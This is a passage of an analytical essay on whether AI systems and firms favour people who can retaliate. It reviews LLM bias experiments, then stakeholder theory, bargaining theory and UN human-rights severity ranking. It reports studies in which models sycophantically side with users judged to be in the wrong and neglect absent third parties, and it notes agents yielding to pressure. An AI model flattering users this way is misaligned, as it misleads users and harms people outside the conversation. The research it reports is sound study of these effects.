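| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.0 | 92.0 | 86.8 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.5 | 92.3 | 80.5 | 48 |
| GPT-4o | 68.2 | 81.0 | 74.8 | 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 | 51.9 | 30.2 | 11–13 |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 2.3 | 20.4 | 14.9 | 11–13 |

The three large proprietary models strongly favored people from the Global South, and national income explains most of this preference. If one Global South country was ten times richer than another, its requester's odds of being chosen were nine to ten times lower. The models chose people from Ethiopia, Rwanda and Uganda in nearly every comparison, but seldom chose people from Qatar or the United Arab Emirates, which the classification also counts as Global South. At equal national incomes, Claude had no clear preference, Gemini slightly favored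 the South, and GPT-4o leaned toward the North.

This counts against the idea that language models generally favor whoever has more resources. But the models used a country's average income as a proxy for one person's need, which can be wrong. A lecturer at a struggling American college might need the article more than a well-funded scientist in Rwanda, yet Gemini chose American requesters in only 5 percent of comparisons and Claude in 8 percent. Claude declined to choose in 3.3 percent of its responses, typically on the grounds that choosing by nationality would be discrimination, but it chose by nationality in nearly all the others.

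Llama and Gemma, the two small models, favored the Global North even at equal incomes. Both are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. AlDahoul and colleagues point out that the models can run on laptops and phones, which makes them natural candidates for personal email assistants. The small models differ from the large ones in size, safety training and training data, so the experiment can't show which of these caused the reversal.

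Listing the Global South requester first multiplied that person's odds of success by about 4.5 on average. Llama chose the first person in 95 percent of prompts that listed the Global North requester first, and in 55 percent of those that listed the Global South requester first. If an email assistant read messages in order of arrival, a similar bias could favor people who write early over those who are slower to make a claim, like the residents of the New York neighborhoods where fallen trees went unreported for longer.

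In a second experiment, the models chose among four people from the same country with different academic ranks. Most models favored PhD candidates over tenured professors, and GPT-4o did so in all but one of its 1,568 decisions. Claude, however, chose the professor 72.7 percent of the time when the request was for a CV. The models chose undergraduates, the lowest rank, in only 355 of 8,288 decisions, and the prompt had listed the undergraduate first in 353 of those.

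The descriptions gave a purpose for the students but not for the postdoctoral researcher or the professor. PhD candidates were "conducting dissertation research" and undergraduates were working on a capstone project. The models mentioned the dissertation in 89 percent of their explanations for choosing a PhD candidate. The prompts also told models to analyze the requesters and avoid arbitrary decisions, which may have made them more likely to consider need.

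People may behave differently from the large models. AlDahoul and colleagues took the idea from Ibrahim and colleagues, who had emailed scientists to request datasets. A fictional Pakistani PhD student received more replies when affiliated with New York University than with a lower-ranked university in Lahore. AlDahoul and colleagues also cite studies of simulated peer review in which language models favored elite institutions and prominent authors. One possible explanation is that a model treats a famous university as evidence of quality when it reviews a paper, but as a sign of lower need when it decides whether to share one.

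The requests in each pair were identical, so when the poorer person was favored, the richer one lost no more than the poorer one would have lost in the reverse case. The experiment does not show whether a model would favor a high-status person with a minor problem over a low-status person with a serious one. The requesters who were passed over also had no way to penalize the professor, whichever country they came from.

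### Prestige in imagined court cases

In a small test described in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) asked five models to judge an employment discrimination case, varying only the company's prestige. The models ordered the prestigious company to pay between about 1.6 and 3 times as much as the ordinary one. Liu's benchmark for human decisions was 3 times.

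The prestigious company paid more, whereas it should have paid less if models were lenient toward powerful defendants. The larger payment does not necessarily show sympathy for employees. A model might assume that the prestigious company's employees had higher salaries and so lost more, or that a larger penalty was needed to affect the company. The ordinary company's employees suffered the same discrimination but received less, much as people with low earnings can receive smaller awards for the same injury.

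Liu's other tests of prestige found smaller effects. In one, either a doctor or a receptionist had stolen from patients. DeepSeek V3.1 gave the doctor about a year longer in prison. The other models that answered gave sentences that differed by about three months or less, some longer for the doctor and some longer for the receptionist. In another test, an expert witness came from either Yale or Ohio State, and the models rated on a ten-point scale how likely they were to impose a death sentence. The witness's university changed the models' ratings by 0.1 to 0.6 points and people's ratings by 1.5 points.

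In another test, on sympathy for victims, the models rated the moral character of a student who had lent a classmate her iPad. If the classmate broke it, the student's rating rose by 0.5 to 1.9 points on a nine-point scale, although her own behavior was the same. Human raters raised their ratings by about 0.5. The models seem to have responded to harm at least as readily as people do, even though the student did not complain or threaten anyone. But the prompt told them exactly what had happened to her, and powerless people often can't count on a model being told how they were harmed.

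These results need replication before they can support firm conclusions. Liu averaged ten valid answers for each version of a case, and the answers varied widely. Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards against the companies, for example, ranged from $20 million to $325 million. Claude Sonnet 4 gave no usable answers about the doctor and receptionist or the expert witness.

### People who are not in the conversation

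Liu's prompts described each case from a neutral point of view. In ordinary use, the person describing a conflict to a chatbot is usually involved in it. Researchers have studied how models respond to such accounts as part of their work on sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user too much.

In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 4,000 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a conflict and readers judge who was in the wrong. The top-voted comment had blamed the poster in 2,000 of these posts and cleared the poster in the other 2,000. On average, the models cleared 42 percent of the posters whom the comments had blamed, with individual models ranging from 18 to 65 percent.

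One of those authors had left bags of trash hanging from a branch in a park with no bins. The Reddit comment said that visitors were supposed to take their trash home and that the bags could attract vermin. GPT-4o cleared the author and praised the intention to clean up. Its answer did nothing for the people who would have to deal with the trash, who were not in the conversation.

A larger study gave similar results. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. When Reddit readers had judged a poster to be in the wrong, the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51 percent of cases. Across a wider range of questions, the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did.

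The researchers also collected 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as lying about when a document was sent or copying a supervisor's signature onto other work. Models affirmed the action in 47 percent of the responses that took an explicit position, but the typical model took one on only about 1,400 of the statements. Some of the actions harmed only the user, so the figure does not measure only neglect of other people.

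Reddit readers also had only the author's account, yet they sided with the absent person, so missing information can't fully explain why the models did not. The readers' verdicts can be wrong, and they reflect the views of people who use that forum.

Siding with the user could also affect the absent person. In three experiments with 2,405 people, Cheng and colleagues compared responses that affirmed the user's behavior with responses that did not. In two of the experiments, participants read a single reply to a Reddit post they imagined having written. In the third, they talked with a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives. People who received affirming responses were more convinced that they were right. They were also less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by about 28, 21 and 10 percent in the three experiments.

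The effect was smallest in the live conversation, which is closest to ordinary use. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), a preprint, Cheng and colleagues also measured what people said they were willing to do, and did not check whether the other people in the conflicts received fewer apologies. For the imagined conflicts, they chose four posts in which GPT-4o had judged the poster not at fault and readers had disagreed. This was a sensible way to study the effect of such answers, but it does not show how often people receive them.

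Participants nevertheless trusted the affirming models more and were more inclined to use them again, so training on users' ratings may reinforce the problem. The problem predates the flattering update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, since the researchers tested a version of GPT-4o from before that update, according to the preprint. They tested all the models between March and August 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current models.

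The Reddit studies show that models often side with the user when readers did not. They do not show how much of this depends on who is speaking, since a model might have more lenient standards than Reddit readers. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes a way to find out, which is to give a model the same conflict from each person's point of view. If the model tells both people that they did nothing wrong, its verdict depends on who is speaking. The paper also compares consumer apps with the interfaces that developers use, and according to its title, the two differ. Tests run through a developer interface may therefore not reflect what ordinary users get.

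Researchers have not settled on how to measure sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) calls the earlier work by Cheng and colleagues a preliminary framework and argues that it may miss some kinds of sycophancy. It proposes a validated scale for questions with no clear right answer, which include most disputes about how people should treat each other.

A model that always sided with its user would be biased against absent people, whether or not they were powerful. It would favor the tenant over the landlord when the tenant was asking, and the landlord when the landlord was. But powerful people lose less from this neglect because they have other ways to defend themselves. A landlord can still go to court if a chatbot sides with the tenant, while a tenant in the reverse position may not be able to afford a lawyer.

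The Reddit posts at least mentioned the people involved, but a prompt with only distances and fuel prices would leave out the renters on the truck route. A model could then neglect them without siding with anyone. Tests of sycophancy can't measure this kind of neglect, so a developer might instead have to prompt the model to list the people a decision affects.

### Testing the ability to retaliate

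Neglect of absent people has the broadest support of these concerns, appearing in most of the models tested and across thousands of conflicts. Shapira and colleagues' cases show that agents can yield to pressure in ways that harm other people, but not that they usually do. The evidence on status is mixed. Large models mostly favored people from poorer countries, while two small models favored those from richer countries, and prestige sometimes made a defendant worse off.

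None of these experiments tested the expected-cost rule directly by varying only a party's ability to retaliate while keeping the harm the same. A researcher could do this by describing to a model two neighborhoods where a new truck route would cause the same injuries, and saying that residents of one could afford to sue. The prompt should also say that both neighborhoods had equally strong evidence and legal claims, since the model might otherwise take the threat of a lawsuit as a sign of a better case.

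The model would have to choose which of two neighborhoods to send trucks past, because AlDahoul and colleagues' pilot suggests that asking about each one separately can hide a preference. The researcher would need to list each neighborhood first equally often and switch which one could sue. If, in more than half of the trials, the model chose the neighborhood that could not sue, it would be responding to the ability to retaliate.

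The researcher could then make the injuries in that neighborhood steadily worse until the model changed its choice. In the earlier example, an agent following the expected-cost rule kept sending trucks past the renters until they faced 12 times the suburb's harm. If a model switched at 1.1 times, the lawsuit would affect its choice only when the two harms were nearly equal.

Researchers could also run the test with and without an instruction to keep the company's costs down. If the bias appeared only with the instruction, the business deploying the model could remove the bias by changing the prompt. If it appeared without the instruction, the developer would need to look for the cause in the model's training.

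## How moral theories separate a claim from the power to press it

A test like this could show that a language model gives weight to people's ability to sue, but not whether the model was wrong to do so. That depends on what the truck company owes the people who live beside the road. Moral theorists disagree about where such claims come from, but most deny that a claim gets stronger because the person making it can retaliate. The main exceptions are theories that treat justice as a kind of bargain, in which each side's share depends partly on how well it could do without the other.

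### Considering people and owing them something

Companies often present a list of everyone a decision might affect as evidence of their ethics. Goodpaster (1991) was more critical of this practice in *Business Ethics and Stakeholder Analysis*. He distinguished stakeholder analysis, which identifies the affected parties and the likely effects on them, from stakeholder synthesis, which turns this information into a decision. A haulage company could thoroughly study every household on both routes just to find out which ones might cause it trouble.

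Goodpaster compared two ways of making the decision. In strategic synthesis, managers consider other groups' interests only as a means of serving shareholders. In multi-fiduciary synthesis, managers serve every group's interests for that group's own sake, as a trustee serves a beneficiary. He thought the strategic approach seemed to produce business without ethics, while the multi-fiduciary approach seemed to produce ethics without business.

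The expected-cost rule is a strategic synthesis because a renter's asthma matters to the agent only if it costs the company money. Goodpaster quotes a 1970 essay by the philosopher John Ladd, who observed that organizations considered individuals' needs only as "limiting operating conditions". A lawsuit from the suburb would be such a condition, but an illness nobody can trace to the trucks would not.

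Goodpaster suggests in a note that including powerless parties in the analysis may indicate whether managers care about how they affect people or are thinking only strategically about how people affect them. He also quotes Freeman's 1984 book, which advises managers to be "willing to ignore certain groups who will have little or no impact". Freeman's definition of a stakeholder includes the renters because the trucks affect them, but a manager who followed this advice could leave them out again.

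The multi-fiduciary approach would include the renters, but a fiduciary has to put the beneficiary's interests first, and nobody can put the suburb, the renters, the customers and the shareholders all first. Goodpaster adds that American corporate law gives directors broad latitude but expects them to reason from the company's long-term economic interest, because they are accountable to investors. He uses the term "stakeholder paradox" to describe how ethical values that go beyond strategy seem essential to corporate decisions, yet in some ways illegitimate.

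His solution was to keep managers' fiduciary duty to shareholders but limit what it can require. He named the limit the Nemo Dat Principle, after a Latin maxim that nobody can give what he does not have. Under this principle, investors cannot expect managers to act against the community's reasonable ethical expectations. If the owner of a truck may not endanger her neighbors' health to save a little fuel, she can't authorize a manager or a program to do it for her. The renters therefore have a claim on the company, even though they are not its beneficiaries and may never be able to enforce that claim.

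### Why findings about managers leave the question open

Donaldson and Preston (1995), in *The Stakeholder Theory of the Corporation*, separated three kinds of stakeholder theory that other scholars had tended to mix. Jones, Felps and Bigley phrased them as three questions: how a firm does relate to its stakeholders (descriptive), what happens if it relates to them in certain ways (instrumental), and how it should relate to them (normative). Each question needs a different type of evidence or argument.

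Donaldson and Preston held that the normative part supports the other two. In their view, the interests of all stakeholders have intrinsic value, so each group deserves consideration for its own sake, not merely because it can advance the interests of another group such as shareholders. A group is a stakeholder because it has a legitimate interest in the company, whether or not the company has any interest in the group. They also distinguished stakeholders from influencers such as the media, which have influence over a company but no stake in it. Job applicants are stakeholders even though they have no influence over the company.

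If every study of managers agreed with Parent and Deephouse that power has the largest effect on salience, that would help predict what the next manager will do. Concluding that managers should favor powerful people requires a further premise, such as that managers usually give people the attention they deserve. A survey of managers' attention can't establish that premise, because checking it requires a separate standard of what people deserve.

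Evidence about profits has the same limitation. Even if companies that gave in to their strongest critics earned more, a manager would still need a reason to think the extra money justified neglecting everyone else. Evidence that managers attend to power doesn't show that they act wrongly either, since a manager who spends all week with a safety regulator may be doing what she should.

Donaldson and Preston argued that if their stakeholder theory rested on surveys of managers, its supporters would have to abandon it as soon as managers lost interest in stakeholders. They thought few supporters would do so, which suggests that the theory rests on something else.

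Applying a moral standard still requires facts. Someone who thinks the company must not make its neighbors ill needs to know whether the fumes cause asthma, how many people live on each route and what a detour would cost. These facts concern the harm and the alternatives, not whom managers usually listen to.

In *Triadic Stakeholder Theory Revisited*, Marcoux argues that Donaldson and Preston's three theses are not truly distinct and that the normative one has little moral substance. The idea of intrinsic value is indeed thin, since it implies only that the company may not treat the renters' health as worthless. It doesn't settle how much their health should count against the suburb's or against the cost of a detour. In *How Values Ground Value Creation*, Donaldson (2021) recalls that many scholars had hoped the three approaches would converge in a "managerial" one that went beyond describing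 existing situations. To guide a manager, such an approach would need a fuller account of where claims come from.

### Respect for persons

Immanuel Kant held that people should treat humanity, in themselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. William Evan and R. Edward Freeman applied this idea to companies in a 1988 essay on what they called Kantian capitalism. They proposed that a company may not violate other people's legitimate rights to determine their own future, and is responsible for the effects of its actions on others. Neither principle refers to what those people can do to the company, so under both, the renters have the same standing as the suburb.

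The idea of using someone merely as a means doesn't describe the renters' situation well. The company uses its drivers to move goods, and Kantians can ask whether the drivers have freely agreed to the terms. But it doesn't use the renters for anything, and its trucks would run just as well if the renters all moved away. The company fails to treat them as ends, people whose health is itself a reason to choose another road.

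Freeman also argues, in a passage quoted in *Implementing stakeholder participation as "egalitarian bidding"* (Alberti, Güth and colleagues, 2020), that each stakeholder group has a right not to be treated as a means and therefore must take part in deciding the firm's future direction. He lists suppliers, customers, employees, stockholders, managers and the local community. The renters might count as part of the local community. But if a distant company's chatbot invents a criminal record for a plumber, the plumber does not obviously belong to any of these groups.

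Alberti and colleagues tried to turn the principle that people should not be treated as mere means into rules a company could follow. They argue that people are protected against being used if they can leave without losing much or can veto a decision. A taxi driver, for example, is not a mere means to her passenger's journey if she can refuse the fare. Her protection is more doubtful if a group of drivers assigns fares by majority vote. Alberti and colleagues therefore propose a procedure in which groups have vetoes and can pay each other compensation.

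The procedure covers only employees, leaving out the people with no contract with the company whom some versions of stakeholder theory include. That limit is reasonable for a first attempt, but it excludes the people whom power-based ranking is most likely to neglect. The renters can't easily leave, because moving costs money, and the company doesn't need their consent. Exit and veto are forms of bargaining power, so a procedure that relies on them protects only people who have been given that power.

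Kantian respect doesn't necessarily favor stakeholder theory over its rivals. The economist Milton Friedman, who argued that the social responsibility of business is to increase its profits, also rejected coercion and favored voluntary cooperation. Alberti and colleagues read this as a Kantian commitment, though Friedman thought general legal rules could satisfy it. *Kantian Capitalism and the Stakeholder Model* makes the related criticism that Freeman relies on the same moral foundation as the classic theory of the firm. Bowie (1998), in *A Kantian Theory of Capitalism*, thinks a Kantian account of stakeholder relationships is not a complete Kantian theory of the corporation, and notes that Freeman later moved toward pragmatism.

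These disagreements make little difference to the renters' case. The renters never agreed to breathe the fumes, so even someone who trusts voluntary exchange can't use it to justify the harm. Under Kantian respect, the ability to sue is not a reason to protect one district over the other. But Kantian respect doesn't supply a ranking, so a decision-maker would still need a criterion such as severity.

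### Fairness among people who cooperate

Phillips (2003) argues in *Stakeholder Theory and Organizational Ethics* that the term "stakeholder" adds nothing if everyone is one. He bases a more specific obligation on the principle of fair play, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and the political philosopher John Rawls had developed. Under this principle, a group that accepts the benefits of people's cooperation takes on obligations to those who contributed. What it owes them depends on the organization's norms, which all the parties should be able to discuss.

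A company's normative stakeholders are the people to whom it has these obligations. In *Some Key Questions About Stakeholder Theory* (2004), Phillips lists financiers, employees, customers, suppliers and local communities as typical examples. Competitors and activist groups usually don't qualify, because the company has accepted no benefits from them. They may still be derivative stakeholders if they have the power to help or harm the company.

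Phillips's *Stakeholder Legitimacy* (2003) explains why derivative stakeholders, such as a competitor that could drive the company out of business, matter to managers. Managers should respond to the competitor because the company's employees and investors would suffer, not because the competitor deserves anything. In the 1997 salience model, power and legitimacy each raise a party's salience, whereas in Phillips's theory, power matters morally only because of what managers owe to other people.

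A manager may still have to spend more time on a powerful critic than on anyone else. Phillips compares this to someone whose family can come first even though he spends more waking hours working to support them than he spends with them. But someone who moves from one work crisis to the next and never spends time at home may be confused about his priorities, and Phillips thinks managers who neglect normative stakeholders for long are open to the same suspicion. Records of whom managers attend to are therefore not enough to show whether their priorities are wrong.

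The theory works well for the workers at Kodaikanal. Unilever's Indian subsidiary had accepted their labor for years, so it owed them fairness before a rap video publicized their case. Their lack of power in 2006 did not justify offering them less than in 2016.

Phillips's account works less well for people who contribute nothing to a company. The renters don't buy anything from the haulage company, lend it money or drive its trucks. They might qualify as a local community if the company depended on their district for services, but driving through a place is a weak form of cooperation. A stranger whom a chatbot defames has the same problem. Phillips also thinks that a group's voice in decisions and its share of what the company produces should depend on its contribution, so these people would get neither.

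Phillips accepts a similar result for the natural environment and social activists. He holds that neither is a normative stakeholder, since neither has voluntarily contributed to the company or given it benefits that it accepted. They can gain derivative standing if they can affect the company or if its normative stakeholders care about them. For example, a company might protect a river because its customers love the river. The renters would then depend on their own power or on the sympathy of people with better standing, much as the dependent stakeholders in the salience model do.

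Phillips replies that obligations to stakeholders are only one part of morality. A company also has duties that don't arise from cooperation, such as a duty not to harm the environment unnecessarily. Rawls made a similar distinction in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) between obligations, which people acquire through voluntary acts, and natural duties, which they owe to everyone and which include the duty not to injure others. A company that poisons a stranger's well therefore wrongs him, even if he has never heard of the company.

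The reply prevents the theory from implying that companies may do whatever they like to outsiders. But outsiders' protection then comes entirely from the general duty not to harm, rather than from fairness, and a word like "unnecessarily" leaves room for argument, since the company could claim that route B was necessary to keep its prices down. Developers may also mistake Phillips's ranking of stakeholders for a complete guide. A program built that way would weigh employees' interests against customers' and leave out the renters, unless the developer added a separate limit on harm to anyone.

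### Vulnerability to another's choices

In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), the political theorist Robert Goodin argued that people have special responsibilities toward those who are particularly vulnerable to their actions and choices. Claims on this basis don't require any contribution, and the responsibility grows with how much someone can affect another person's interests. Goodin thought this explained people's duties to their children, friends and clients better than promises or consent do, and that it also created duties to strangers. Parents have to feed a newborn, for example, even though it hasn't agreed to anything and can't retaliate if they refuse.

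The expected-cost rule considers what the renters can do to the company. Under Goodin's principle, their claim depends on how the company can affect them, so weakness can make it stronger. A suburban household with savings could install thicker windows or sell its home, so the harm it suffers depends partly on its own choices. A family that can't afford to do either depends more on where the company sends its trucks.

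People can be vulnerable, however, without being poor or lacking legal power. A rich suburban resident with severe asthma may depend on the company's choice as much as anyone on route B, and a developer who only gave extra weight to poor districts would overlook him. The principle concerns how a particular decision could affect particular people, so it is harder to program than an adjustment for income.

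A more serious objection is that people can be vulnerable to a choice without having a right to a different one. A rival haulage firm might go bankrupt if the company found better routes, but the company doesn't have to keep using bad ones for the rival's sake. Ajmani and colleagues describe a similar problem with definitions that count everyone a system affects as a stakeholder, which would give the owners of for-profit prisons a place in the design process. A prison owner's income could depend heavily on whether software recommends shorter sentences.

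Goodin's principle therefore needs a separate account of which interests deserve protection. The renters' case is easy, since almost any moral theory would protect their health and safety. It is much harder to decide when the interest is a job, a business or a neighborhood's character.

### Moral legitimacy in the salience model

Ben Neville, Simon Bell and Gregory Whitwell tried in 2011 to build a moral judgment into the salience model. They argued that salience depends mainly on the moral legitimacy of a stakeholder's claim. They also thought that urgency was irrelevant to identifying stakeholders, and that salience should rise and fall with the degree of each attribute instead of depending on whether the attribute is present.

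Mitchell and colleagues put the early ANC in the same class as the doomsday picketer, because the people in power did not regard its claim as legitimate. By a moral standard, the picketer's claim was not legitimate, but the ANC's was, and it was as legitimate before the ANC gained foreign support as afterwards. A person with no power can therefore have a highly legitimate claim even when the surrounding society rejects it.

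Treating attributes as matters of degree could also help people with serious claims. In the original model, a household that objects to some extra noise and a household whose children can't breathe may both count as legitimate. If legitimacy comes in degrees, the second household's claim can rank higher.

But Neville and colleagues kept power in the model. When two claims are equally legitimate and urgent, the one with more power behind it should still be more salient to managers. That may well be true, and a theory of salience has to describe how managers behave. A developer who wanted to use the model to decide whose claims to put first would have to drop power from the ranking, for the reasons Donaldson and Preston gave.

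Somebody also has to judge which claims are morally legitimate, and some critics argue that such judgments themselves reflect power. Even when managers correctly judge a claim to be legitimate, they may give it too little attention. In the Spanish survey, managers considered the environmental demands of the global community and future generations about as legitimate as owners' demands, but gave owners more attention.

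### Justice as a bargain

All four approaches assume that people can have claims on a company even if the company gains nothing by honoring them. Theories of justice as mutual advantage do not start from that assumption. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that moral rules are the terms on which rational people would agree to cooperate, each trying to do as well as possible. Nobody will rationally accept less than they could get without an agreement, so what each person could get without one affects the terms.

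This view has attractions. It gives a selfish person a reason to be just, whereas Kant's principle may not move him. It also doesn't require people to agree first about whose claims are legitimate, which can help when they disagree deeply about morality. A strong bargaining position isn't always a sign of injustice, either. A nurse with two job offers can ask for better pay than a nurse with one, and few people would think she was bullying the hospital.

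The mathematician John Nash published a formula for such bargains in 1950. Suppose two parties can divide 100 units if they agree. If they don't, the first gets a fallback payoff of 40 and the second gets 0. Assume that each party values every extra unit equally. The Nash bargaining solution is the division that maximizes the product of their gains over those fallbacks:

(first party's share − 40) × (second party's share − 0)

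An equal division leaves the parties 10 and 50 above their fallbacks, for a product of 500. If the first party gets 70 and the second gets 30, each gains 30 and the product is 900, the highest possible. This is the same as giving each party its fallback and splitting the remaining 60 equally. Gauthier preferred a formula based on how much each party concedes from the most it could hope for, but it also gives 70 and 30 here.

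Nash derived his solution from a few conditions, such as that the parties should leave no gains unused and that parties in identical positions should get the same. None of the conditions concerns how the parties got their fallbacks. In this example, each extra unit of fallback raises the first party's share by half a unit, whether that unit comes from hard work, inheritance or theft.

Threats can improve a bargaining position too. Suppose the first party can commit to punishing the second if they fail to agree, which would reduce its own payoff by 10 and the second party's by 20. The fallbacks become 30 and −20, and the solution becomes 75 and 25. The first party gains 5 units by threatening a punishment that it never has to carry out.

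The truck company is in an even stronger position. Suppose the trucks do the renters 300 units of harm, the renters have no chance of winning a lawsuit, and the company could pay 60 to use a road with no houses. If harm and money are measured in the same units, moving the trucks produces a joint gain of 240. The Nash solution gives each side 120 of it, so the renters would have to pay the company 180, which covers the 60 for the detour and the company's 120 share of the gain.

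The renters would be paying not to be harmed, assuming they had the money. If they instead had an enforceable right to keep the trucks away, the company would have to pay them at least 300 for permission, so it would take the other road for 60 and the renters would pay nothing. Both cases use the same bargaining formula with different starting points.

Gauthier saw this problem and adapted John Locke's proviso to address it. Under his version, people may not enter the bargain with advantages they gained by making others worse off. This rules out the kind of threat that raised the first party's share to 75, and seems to forbid the company from charging the renters for relief from its own fumes. Gauthier's theory therefore protects weak parties much better than a simple contest of strength would.

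However, Gauthier accepts the restriction because it makes stable cooperation possible. The company has nothing to gain from cooperating with the renters, so that reason doesn't apply to its dealings with them. Gauthier accepted that a morality tied to mutual benefit excludes some beings, including animals and people with severe congenital disabilities. Phillips can appeal to duties that people owe to everyone, but someone who thinks all moral duties come from mutual advantage can't give that reply.

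### Rawls on threat advantage

Rawls was objecting to an example from a 1954 lecture by the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite. Braithwaite imagined Luke, a pianist, and Matthew, a jazz trumpeter, who live in adjoining flats with poor soundproofing and can only play at the same hour. He used bargaining theory to divide the evenings between them, giving Luke 17 of every 43 and Matthew 26. Matthew got more because he would mind less if they both played at once, so his threat to play every night was more credible than Luke's.

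In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls denied that giving to each according to his threat advantage is a conception of justice at all. Such a conception is supposed to settle conflicting claims so that people don't have to settle them by force or cunning. It therefore has to rank claims by features that don't depend on anyone's power to intimidate. Matthew's tolerance for noise gives him an advantage in the quarrel, but it isn't a reason to give him more evenings to play.

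Rawls's alternative was to imagine people choosing principles behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own wealth, talents or position in society. Alberti and colleagues trace an early version of the idea to the economist William Vickrey in 1945. Someone who didn't know whether she lived in the suburb or beside route B could not favor the suburb for having better lawyers. She would have good reason to reject a rule that protected her children's health less if she turned out to be a renter.

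Rawls designed this method for a society's basic institutions, so applying it to a decision about trucks is only an analogy. He also described society as a cooperative venture for mutual advantage and mostly set aside people who could not take a full part in it. His objection still explains what is wrong with charging the renters 180. They would pay because they are too weak to hold the company accountable for harming them, not because they owe anything.

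Defenders of bargaining can reply that terms which ignore threats may not hold, because a powerful party that expects to do better alone will leave, and the agreement will then protect nobody. This is a serious practical objection, but it does not justify the full bargaining solution. In the first example, the stronger party's fallback is worth 40 and an equal division gives it 50, so it has no reason to leave, though it may hold out in the hope of 70. It would do better by leaving only if its fallback exceeded 50.

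Powerful parties may also accept less than they could demand. Bridoux and Vishwanathan argue that powerful stakeholders may support a strategy that benefits all stakeholders because it can increase the value a company creates over the longer term. They add that these stakeholders may also care about fairness itself, since it makes their own future treatment less uncertain and lets them see themselves as moral people. Their argument is theoretical, so it doesn't show how often powerful parties hold back. The expected long-term benefit also comes from giving more to other primary stakeholders, such as employees or suppliers, who can create more value in return, whereas the renters have no such value to offer.

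In the original choice between the two truck routes, the company is the party most likely to reject fair terms. Sending the trucks past the suburb would add 45 units to its expected costs. If its routing agent counted harm to the renters in full, the company could switch to a cheaper agent that didn't, and a competitor that had already switched could undercut its prices. A law requiring every haulage company to count the same harms would remove most of that pressure, because no company could save money by ignoring them.

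## Ranking affected people by severity of harm

Even if a law made every haulage company count the same harms, each company would still have to decide which to deal with first. A widely used answer comes from the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the United Nations Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under them, a company should find out whose rights its business could harm, judge how severe each harm would be, and try to prevent or reduce all the harms. If it can't address them all at once, it should start with the most severe.

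### The procedure in the UN Guiding Principles

*Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), a proposal for assessing AI systems, explains that the severity of a harm has three parts. Scale is how grave the harm is, scope is how many people it affects, and remediability is how far those people can be restored to a situation at least as good as the one before the harm. A harm is more severe if it is graver, affects more people or is harder to undo.

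Companies should also act early when delay would make a harm impossible to remedy. A tenant who faces eviction on Friday may need help before someone with a worse problem that will be just as easy to fix next month. Her deadline matters even if she doesn't know about it, whereas urgency in the salience model depends partly on how critical the matter seems to claimants.

The haulage company would start by finding out how badly its trucks could hurt people on each route, how many they could hurt, and whether those people would recover. Noise stops when the trucks leave, but lung damage may be permanent. The renters' harm was three times the suburb's, and if it consists mainly of serious illness and injury, the company would put the renters first. Their 5 percent chance of making the company pay would not affect the ranking.

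The company would still have duties after moving the trucks to route A, because people in the suburb have rights too. It would have to reduce the noise and accidents there, or pay for the road with no houses. The UN procedure sets the order in which a company deals with harms, but a low place in that order doesn't make a harm acceptable.

The UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework calls the rights at risk of the most severe harm a company's "salient" human rights issues. This nearly reverses the management sense of the word. The renters have low salience in the 1997 model if managers barely notice them, but under the reporting framework, damage to their lungs could be the company's most salient issue even if no manager has noticed it. Powerful people can also suffer severe harm, and may then be salient in both senses.

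### From the Turing Institute to the Council of Europe

Leslie, Burr and their co-authors wrote their proposal at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. It was for the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organization that was preparing rules on AI. The proposal includes questionnaires for teams that build AI systems. In one, a team must say which affected groups are "most and least powerful" and whose influence is limited.

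Leslie and colleagues want teams to use the answers to identify the people who are most vulnerable, most affected and least influential, and to take special care to involve them. They also ask how differences in power could affect who gets the system's benefits and who bears its risks.

The team first answers these questions internally, so it could leave out people it hasn't thought of. To find them, Leslie and colleagues suggest "snowballing", in which the groups a team already knows about lead it to others. This depends on the groups knowing each other, and a homeowner in the suburb may never have met anyone from route B.

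The proposal also contains a scoring method for a first estimate of each possible harm:

risk index number = gravity + number of people affected + likelihood

Each term is a score on a short scale. In the proposal's example, a threat to people's lives or their physical or psychological integrity scores 4 for gravity, 1 for the number affected and 2 for likelihood, and the total of 7 counts as high risk. Exposure to humiliation scores 3, 1 and 1, and the total of 5 counts as low risk. Likelihood here is the chance that the harm happens, whereas q in the expected-cost rule was the chance that the victim makes someone pay for it.

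Because the scores are added, a high likelihood can make up for low severity. A harm with the maximum combined score for gravity and numbers, 6, totals 7 if it has the lowest likelihood, and so does a harm with a combined score of 3 and the highest likelihood. A team might therefore give an unlikely disaster the same priority as a lesser harm that is almost certain. Leslie and colleagues partly guard against this by requiring the team to check with experts and stakeholders that the disaster really is unlikely. They told the Council that this part of their framework was new and asked it to examine that part closely.

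The full assessment, done later with affected people or their representatives, adds remediability. Leslie and colleagues grade this from harms that people can easily overcome, such as irritation or lost time, to irreversible ones, such as death. They point out that vulnerable and marginalized groups are often less resilient. A wrongly stopped benefit payment might inconvenience a family with savings, but one without savings could lose its home. Damages based on lost earnings often give less to people with low incomes, but considering remediability can give their losses more weight.

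Leslie and colleagues also judge scope by more than the number of people affected. A system for allocating welfare benefits may affect a small part of a city's population but most of its poor residents, so teams should consider what share of each group it affects. Teams should also look for harms that accumulate. If five haulage companies each send a few trucks past the renters, each could truthfully report that its own trucks do little damage, even though the combined fumes make people ill.

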